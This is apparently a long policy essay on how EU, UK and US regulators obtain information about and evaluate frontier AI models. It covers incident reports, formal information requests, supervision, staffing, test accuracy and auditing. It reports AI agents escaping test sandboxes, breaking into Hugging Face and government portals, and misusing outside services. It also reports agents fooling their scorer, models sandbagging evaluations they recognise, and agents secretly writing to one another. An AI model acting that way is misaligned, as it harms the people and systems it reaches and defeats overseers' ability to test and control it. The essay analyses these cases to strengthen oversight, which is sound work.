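Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The officials were better placed to know what the Commission had received, though they had a reason to say the system worked.

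Benifei's complaint applies better to a later case. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported another case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion board.

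Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it had reported only the gravest of the three. That reading may be lawful. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and agents that only post messages on a website may cause none of these. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The smaller incidents were the useful warnings, since agents at OpenAI were already misusing outside services in May, two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

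Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to warn a government outside their jurisdiction, even when the developer's agents have entered that government's systems. That government may have to rely on the company's goodwill, and may learn of the incident after others do. OpenAI, for example, was late in notifying Australia that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

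No US federal statute yet requires developers to report AI incidents. On 4 October, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. The force has until 1 February 2027. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said the force was considering mandatory incident reports and wanted a process for companies and agencies to respond together. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

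Those applications hurt nobody, so they would fall outside all four of California's categories. They still involved an agent acting on a live government system during a test, much as the more harmful incidents did. A federal rule broad enough to cover them would also bring in many trivial reports, and companies would resist handing over evidence that could lead to a fine. American aviation deals with this by having two separate kinds of report. Airlines must notify investigators of accidents immediately, while pilots who report their own inadvertent mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA usually escape a penalty. A similar split would suit AI if companies could not use the confidential system to hide serious incidents.

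### Formal requests under Article 91

A regulator that doubts what it has received can ask for more. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. American prosecutors can similarly demand information by subpoena, which California has done with AI developers.

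The Commission could not use Article 91 until 2 August 2026 and had to rely on cooperation before then. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mätzler described the earlier approach as very cooperative, but wrote that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying in some other way.

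Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of the letters seem to have been about copyright. The safety questions went to a smaller group of the most advanced developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

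She did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Five days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier volunteered documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relayed that report without verifying it. She also noted that the requests covered security, including whether the companies ran their models in environments from which the models could not escape.

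The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explained that the Commission distinguishes a simple request from one it makes by formal decision. According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. A developer can therefore delay somewhat, although it risks antagonising the office that will judge its other conduct.

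Both companies answered the first round of questions. The Commission then sent them a second set, this time about the incidents themselves, but sources disagree about when. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon during the Web Summit, a technology conference, that the questions had gone out the previous Friday (6 November). Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, wrote in December that the Commission had contacted the companies in October about the incidents.

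The November date is more reliable because the Commissioner gave it on the record within days of the event. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company, which matches one in August and one in November. Bloomberg's sources may have been thinking of the month when the first recipients' names became public, or of an informal contact that the Commission did not count as a request.

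In the second round, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that she needed to ask because the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, not only these two, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

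Her last remark points to the main limit of Article 91. The first round of questions was about safeguards, and a company can describe a sandbox accurately without mentioning that agents have escaped from it. Officials can ask about an escape only once they suspect one happened. Even if they ask directly how many incidents there have been, they learn only about those the company has found. Anthropic found its three only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so if the Commission had asked in June, Anthropic could have answered "none" in good faith. The fines for negligently incomplete answers should encourage companies to search before they reply, but the Act does not say how thorough a search must be.

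The companies' second replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, a French technology site and the only source for that date. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would require the Commission to overcome the Act's exemption for research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had announced no finding against either company.

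The Commission had no power to demand answers until three weeks after the attack, which explains part of the delay. The general questionnaire in August added to it. By then OpenAI had publicly admitted the attack and Anthropic had described its three break-ins, so the AI Office could have asked both companies the November questions in its first letter.

### Access to the models

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the answers it received under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), the connection customers' software uses to reach a model, or through other technical means, including access to source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Developers that refuse access can be fined.

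A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission about a model. If a simple majority of members approve the alert, the Commission can use it as grounds to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control and the difficulty of monitoring new ones, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The alerts give outside experts some influence over which models the AI Office examines, though they too can act only on what they have been able to learn.

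Before August, regulators needed each company's consent to get access. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by the American radio station KFGO. The Commission had not yet decided who would use the access OpenAI offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Regnier named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the Commission's technology department as candidates.

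Officials can use access to a model to test a developer's claims about what it can do. An ordinary API connection is poorly suited to this because the model's safeguards are still in place and can hide some of its abilities. Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not expressly mention versions without safeguards, but its wording on other technical means of access is broad enough to support a demand for one.

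Even complete access to a model would not reveal what it had done in the past. An evaluator testing GPT-5.6 Sol in September could have measured its hacking skill, but could not have learned from the model that its agents had used a message board in June. That evidence was in OpenAI's logs, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91. Officials investigating an incident therefore need the power to request records as well as access to the model, and they need the developer to have kept the logs.

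### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees can tell officials about things the officials did not know to ask about. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, a complaint form for the public, and a separate channel for companies that build products on another developer's model, as 高 and Mätzler both describe. These companies know more than most outsiders because they are the developer's customers, and they can report poor documentation or security that they encounter.

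SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting that they reasonably believe their company has broken the law or that its conduct poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the computing cluster and notices something strange may not qualify, and a contractor probably does not.

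A whistleblower usually sees only part of what happened and may misunderstand it. Officials cannot require anyone to come forward, and a month without reports may mean that a company is safe or that its staff are afraid to speak. Employees must also be alarmed enough to take the risk of reporting. Better legal protection would have made no difference at OpenAI in June, because the on-call staff did not believe they had anything to report.

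### The case for supervision

All of these channels require someone to decide that a matter is worth reporting or asking about. Under *supervision*, officials instead have continuous access to non-public information and discretion over when to intervene. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, argues that this would suit frontier AI better than fixed rules. Wills takes the idea from banking, where supervisors can, without opening an investigation, read internal documents, interview employees at every level and review new products before launch.

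Under his proposal, a legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would start by giving officials regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. Officials could then observe internal meetings and ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first they would mostly spread good practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

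The argument for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier AI safe. Supervisors can learn while the technology changes and postpone strict requirements until the evidence supports them. They can also see how a company uses models internally, including models it has not yet released or never will. Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials.

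A government supervisor with routine access to OpenAI's security alerts could have read about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, without suspecting anything or waiting for the company to call it an incident. The supervisor would still have had to notice the alert among what were probably a great many others, and understand it better than OpenAI's own staff did. But a supervisor has one advantage over staff, which is having no test to finish or release date to meet.

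Regulators can learn of problems early and still not do enough about them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully recognized the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. The supervisors had far more access to the bank than the AI Office has to any developer.

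Wills acknowledges several drawbacks, including a risk to confidentiality. A supervisor would hold details of unreleased models, security flaws and test results from several competing companies, and an attacker could steal all of it from one office. Inspecting sensitive records on the developer's premises would reduce that risk but make officials more dependent on the developer's staff and equipment. Companies would also have reason to worry if supervisors, even with good intentions, used what they learned at one laboratory to advise its rivals.

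Another risk is capture, in which officials become too deferential to the companies they oversee. The risk is greater in AI because developers can offer officials much higher salaries, and an official who hopes to join a company may avoid a quarrel with it. Wijk and colleagues faced a milder form of this pressure because they investigated at OpenAI's invitation, which a supervisor with a legal right of entry would not need. Banking regulators rotate examiners between banks so that they do not grow too close to one, but rotation is difficult in AI because there are only a handful of companies and each takes months to understand.

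Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. Wills sees an advantage in being able to give cooperative companies lighter oversight, since this rewards openness. It could also reward charm or political connections, and a developer might not know what it had to do to earn the same treatment. The AI Office already exercises some such discretion. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer had received the August safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. That may have been a sensible way to use a small staff, but a company that received the questions could not tell whether a competitor had given equally good answers in private.

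Wills thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable, and he is probably right about confidentiality and capture. Unequal treatment is harder to correct, because the information that would justify treating two developers differently is often information the supervisor must keep secret. A legislature could require supervisors to explain their decisions to a court or an inspector general with access to the files, who could compare how supervisors treated each company.

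## What regulators lack in expertise, and what it does to their decisions

Officials who obtain a developer's records still have to understand them. Even OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' message board in June and let the test continue. To do better, a regulator needs people who know how the models work, tools for testing them, access to versions worth testing, and enough speed to reach a conclusion before the developer moves on to its next model. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each have an office with some of these, but none has them all along with the power to make a developer comply.

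### Staff, budgets and pay

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but only a minority of its staff work on frontier models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, before those powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. Counts from late July are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people in the safety unit, and *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined.

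Nobody has run such an office long enough to know how many people it needs, but the estimates are all well above the present number. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) expects about 40 new contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows, including some for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six, so the Office will lose many of these people once they know the companies well.

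The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body inside the government's technology department, DSIT. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October but did not say what period the money covers.

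The US office is much smaller than the UK institute. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; it was previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has a bill that would double this to $20 million, and he told a hearing in July that the office needed closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US centre's and its staff at more than three times. The official budgets suggest a wider funding gap, about eightfold at $1.35 to the pound.

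| Body | Staff | Budget | Pay | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit | €46.5 million at the start | About $55,000 to $120,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in 2025 | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | No |
| US centre | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million a year | Just under $200,000 at most on the ordinary federal scale | No |

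Transformer reported that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One engineer on $1 million a year would use a tenth of the US centre's budget. To meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a "very large" developer, a company must spend $10 billion on AI over three years, which averages more than 300 times the centre's entire annual budget each year.

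Low pay does not fully explain the AI Office's difficulty hiring, because the UK institute also pays a fraction of what industry does and has hired faster. The UK institute can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The AI Office hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. It also takes several months to hire anyone, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The official who then took over, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but none in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The head of such a unit can delegate testing but must be able to tell when a company's explanation is wrong.

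### Tests without powers, and powers without tests

The UK institute's money and staff have produced results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. This is evidence that a government team can find flaws that a developer's own staff missed. It is only modest evidence about the US centre, which may have reported its findings privately or to security agencies.

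But the UK institute gets access to a new model only if the developer agrees, and it lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 12 October the institute was again testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping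 New AI Security Plans*.

The interruption was short, but Britain could do little about it. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A statute would give Britain some leverage by letting it make testing a condition of sale. But it could not stop the US government from forbidding an American company to hand over a model, and the company might then leave the British market.

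The AI Office can demand access to a model but is still building the means to use that access. Its recruitment notice is for specialists to develop the tools and benchmarks it will use to evaluate models. Outside experts could help, but according to Lawfare, the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff.

A government can also use tests that others have built. In October 2026 the company Scale, in partnership with the US centre, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This saves the centre time and money. But Meta, which trains frontier models itself, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. An agency also needs good chemists of its own to notice if an outside test leaves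 out something important.

The kind of access evaluators get to a model matters as much as whether they are allowed to test it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get narrower access than a developer's own testers. He proposes weighting each hour of testing by the level of access. An hour with the model's full weights would count as one hour, an hour with the ability to retrain the model as 0.7, and an hour on an ordinary API as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of API testing would count as 200. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but the adjustment is sensible because many hours of shallow testing can otherwise look thorough.

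By this measure, a voluntary arrangement sometimes works better than a legal right. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A developer that reluctantly complies with a demand from the AI Office could provide less and dispute what the law requires.

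### Keeping up with new models

Even an office with skilled staff can finish its work too late. In an open letter about hacking risks in April 2026, the UK government cited the AI Security Institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year, which is the length of a first contract at the AI Office. A test that was hard enough when officials commissioned it may therefore be too easy by the time they use it. Such estimates usually measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, so an eightfold rise does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

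When safety reviews have deadlines, a developer can sometimes release a model because the regulator was too slow to evaluate it. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk. If the agency had too few evaluators to finish in time, the review would in effect be a waiting period of up to two months.

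The alternative, forbidding release until the review is complete, protects the public when the agency is slow, but it penalizes developers for the delay and gives officials little reason to hurry. The bill's default of allowing release is reasonable if Congress also pays for the staff. Without enough staff, a developer with a worrying model would have an incentive to submit it when the agency was busiest and least likely to finish the review.

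### What a more accurate test is worth

Poor expertise also makes the test results themselves less reliable, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2 per cent of new models are dangerous enough to block, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but also raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless models. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

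(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.14, or 14 per cent.

Suppose better evaluators cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent without missing dangerous models more often. They might do this by rerunning suspicious results, reading the transcripts and correcting scoring errors.

| Out of 1,000 models | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 16 | 16 |
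| Harmless models flagged | 98 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 14% | 62% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 0.45% | 0.41% |

The better test catches no more dangerous models than the cruder one, and its clean results are barely more reassuring. But it flags far fewer harmless models, so its flags give regulators better grounds for blocking a model. If officials blocked every model the cruder test flagged, they would block about six harmless models for each dangerous one. That would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about six times as much damage as wrongly holding back a harmless one. With the better test, blocking would be worthwhile even if the damage were only about 0.6 times as large.

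Even a 14 per cent chance that a model is dangerous can justify holding it for a few weeks if the harm prevented would be more than about six times the harm of the delay, as it easily would be in a catastrophe. A permanent ban is harder to defend because the developer will challenge it in court. If the judge asks whether the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, a 62 per cent chance would meet that standard but a 14 per cent chance would not. A regulator with weak tests may then learn to act only in the most obvious cases.

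Officials could use the delay to test again. A second test of the same quality, applied to the 114 flagged models, would flag about 13 of the 16 dangerous ones and 10 of the 98 harmless ones. A model that fails both tests has a 57 per cent chance of being dangerous, not far below the result from the better test. But if officials cleared every model that passed the second test, they would miss another three dangerous ones. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if the same team writes both.

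The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 2 per cent of models are dangerous. If 10 per cent were, a flag from the cruder test would be right 47 per cent of the time. A developer and a regulator can therefore agree on a test's accuracy but disagree about how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, because the developer was more confident beforehand that its models were safe. There are too few frontier models yet to estimate the true rate from experience. The calculation also treats every model as either dangerous or safe, when danger is a matter of degree.

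### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Mehta cites 2024 research which found that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise, known as *sandbagging*. In one experiment, the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents showing that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Several models gave wrong answers on purpose. The experiment was artificial because the researchers supplied the motive, and it shows that models can sandbag but not how often they do. But those models were much weaker than today's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set out to fool their scorer without such prompting.

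Suppose that dangerous models hide their abilities in half of the cases where the test would have caught them. The detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and 12 dangerous models pass in every 1,000 models tested, instead of four. A model that passes the cruder test now has a 1.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, not much lower than the 2 per cent that officials assumed before testing. Even with the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, only 45 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous. If the detection rate fell to the false-alarm rate, the result would provide no information about whether a model is dangerous.

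Officials don't know how often models conceal their abilities when they detect a test, so they cannot correct for it. They can still trust some alarming results. If a model breaks into a properly secured test server, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it detected the test. But if it fails, it may lack the skill or be concealing it. Concealment therefore most undermines decisions to clear a model, which regulators make more often than any other kind.

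Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, retrain a model to draw out hidden abilities, examine its internal activity, or compare test results with logs of real use. Most of these methods need more than ordinary API access, and all of them need people who can tell a real inability from a convincingly faked one.

### How the aviation regulator came to depend on Boeing

A regulator short of experts can ask the company to check its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated certification tasks to manufacturers' employees for decades. These employees decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules, while the manufacturer still pays them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing programme of about 1,500.

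The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the project's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in the work on it, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification of the system was adequate. A US House committee found in 2020 that FAA officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that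 Boeing was making the system much more powerful.

The committee also found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with results he considered catastrophic, but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents with delegated authority reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

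Each task the FAA delegated to Boeing left the agency's engineers with less direct knowledge of the aircraft. That made it harder for them to see which later changes mattered, and easier to delegate the next task. The agency could lose expertise this way without anyone bribing an official. But expertise didn't settle every decision. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

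Delegation still has a respectable record. US passenger airlines went almost a decade before 2018 without a fatal accident, flying aircraft that manufacturers had partly certified themselves. The practice worked best where the FAA had long experience of similar designs and could recognise a bad answer, and worst on a new system that its engineers did not understand. In 2020 Congress therefore barred the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

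AI regulators start in a weaker position than the FAA did. The FAA had test pilots, detailed standards and decades of accident records before it delegated so much work to manufacturers, whereas AI regulators have always relied on developers for most of what they know. Almost everything about a frontier model is as unfamiliar to them as MCAS was to the FAA. The lesson from Boeing is that regulators should decide early which judgements their officials must be able to make themselves, such as whether a test allowed agents to reach the internet, and first hire people who can make them.

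### Borrowing and sharing expertise

Special hiring rules are the most direct way to bring in experts. The UK institute can pay more than normal civil service salaries, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had designed it to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could copy the faster hiring process without matching the salaries. It could also open technical posts to non-EU citizens, though it would have to change its citizenship rules and accept some security risk.

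Secondments bring in specialists for a limited period. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the US centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. This suits people who would give up a high salary for two years but not for a career. Their knowledge of current methods becomes outdated quickly after they arrive, so the regulator loses less from short stays than it would in most professions. Short stays are more of a problem for investigations, because a case may lose its best analyst before the company has answered the second set of questions. A secondee from a developer also can't sensibly judge that developer or its rivals.

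Scientific panels provide senior advice cheaply. The EU's panel has 60 members on two-year terms, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Specialists who meet occasionally can tell the AI Office which risks deserve attention and whether a test makes sense, but they cannot replace employees who read a million-word transcript.

Shared testing is more promising because the UK institute's skills and the AI Office's powers would complement each other. In April 2026, the UK offered to work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers", and planned to publish its best practice on model evaluation that July (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

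Governments can share testing methods more easily than results. A developer that voluntarily lets the UK institute test its model may stop if the findings go to an office that can fine it. The United States could also renew its request to withhold models. If every government adopts the same test, they will all miss the same problems, and a developer that trains its model to get around the test will mislead them all. Sharing methods but writing test tasks separately would keep most of the savings and reduce that risk.

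### Capture and the revolving door

Most people who can examine a frontier model have worked, or could work, for a company that makes one. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US centre, led model alignment at OpenAI. Critics of this *revolving door* worry that the prospect of a future job may influence such officials, and that they may also share the companies' assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

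A good argument for hiring former insiders is that they know where a company keeps its records and which reassurances are empty. An office that refuses to hire them has to take more of the company's explanations on trust, which is how the FAA came to depend on Boeing. The UK institute's record of finding vulnerabilities is also evidence that its leaders don't protect their old colleagues, but only partial evidence, because developers generally welcome help in finding flaws. Advising a developer to delay a profitable model would be a harder test, and the institute has no power to enforce such advice.

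Rules on conflicts of interest can help, but they can also make experts harder to recruit and limit the work they can do. An office can require recruits to sell their shares in developers and stay out of decisions about former employers. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the second requirement may exclude recruits from much of the work. The office can also forbid them to join a developer for a period after they leave. A two-year ban would cost someone who could earn $1 million a year at a developer about $2 million, less whatever they earned elsewhere, and many of the best candidates would refuse the job. Requiring recruits to sell their shares would cost them less and deter fewer of them, and it would remove the most direct financial interest.

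Institutions, like individuals, can become dependent on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British government laboratory for biosecurity, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory will not regulate them, but the full amount is more than three times the planned annual budget of the AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models. A minister may be less willing to issue a stern public warning about either company if doing so could harm relations with a donor.

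In the United States, OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This could suggest capture, since companies seldom lobby for a regulator they fear. But OpenAI might also prefer a competent civilian tester to a security agency that could delay its products in secret, and the public might reasonably share that preference.

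The centre's more visible problem has been pressure from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had tested at least one of them but seems to have had little influence on the decision. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

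Regularly publishing its findings would partly protect the centre from both kinds of pressure. Outside researchers could compare the centre's findings with their own and notice if it treated one company more gently than another. Some results would have to stay secret because they describe how to carry out an attack, but the centre could still disclose which models it had tested, for how long, with what access, and whether the developer had fixed the problems it found.

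## Outside auditors and evaluators, and whether their findings bind

A government that cannot hire enough experts can require AI developers to hire them instead. Financial audits have long worked this way. An outside accountant examines records that the public never sees, then signs a statement that investors rely on. An *outside auditor* of AI checks a developer's practices or models against a stated standard. An *evaluator* only tests what a model can do, though one organisation often does both jobs. This arrangement saves public money, but the company being checked usually hires the auditor.

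### The parts of an audit

The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, what standard applies, who reads the report, and what must happen after a bad finding. OpenAI did not fund Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation was subject to OpenAI's terms. The researchers applied no standard, because they were explaining an event rather than checking compliance, and OpenAI did not have to act on their findings.

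An auditor can check whether a company's statements are true, such as a claim that it tests every model before release, or whether its conduct meets a standard that someone else has set. The first check is simpler, but a company can pass it by promising very little.

An auditor's findings also depend on who picks the records. If one in every 100 test transcripts shows agents secretly writing to one another, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such transcript (1 − 0.99^300). If one in 1,000 shows it, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If the developer picks the 300, the auditor cannot calculate the chance.

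### The force of a finding

Suppose an auditor finds that agents under test can reach the internet. The law, or the auditor's contract, could give that finding any of four degrees of force:

| Force | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nothing | Outsiders never learn that the developer ignored it. |
| Published report | Nothing, though customers and officials may react | The developer has a reason to influence the wording. |
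| Comply or explain | Fix the problem, or give written reasons for leaving it | A poor reason may be enough. |
| Condition of release | Keep the model off the market until the auditor is satisfied | A mistaken finding holds back a harmless product. |

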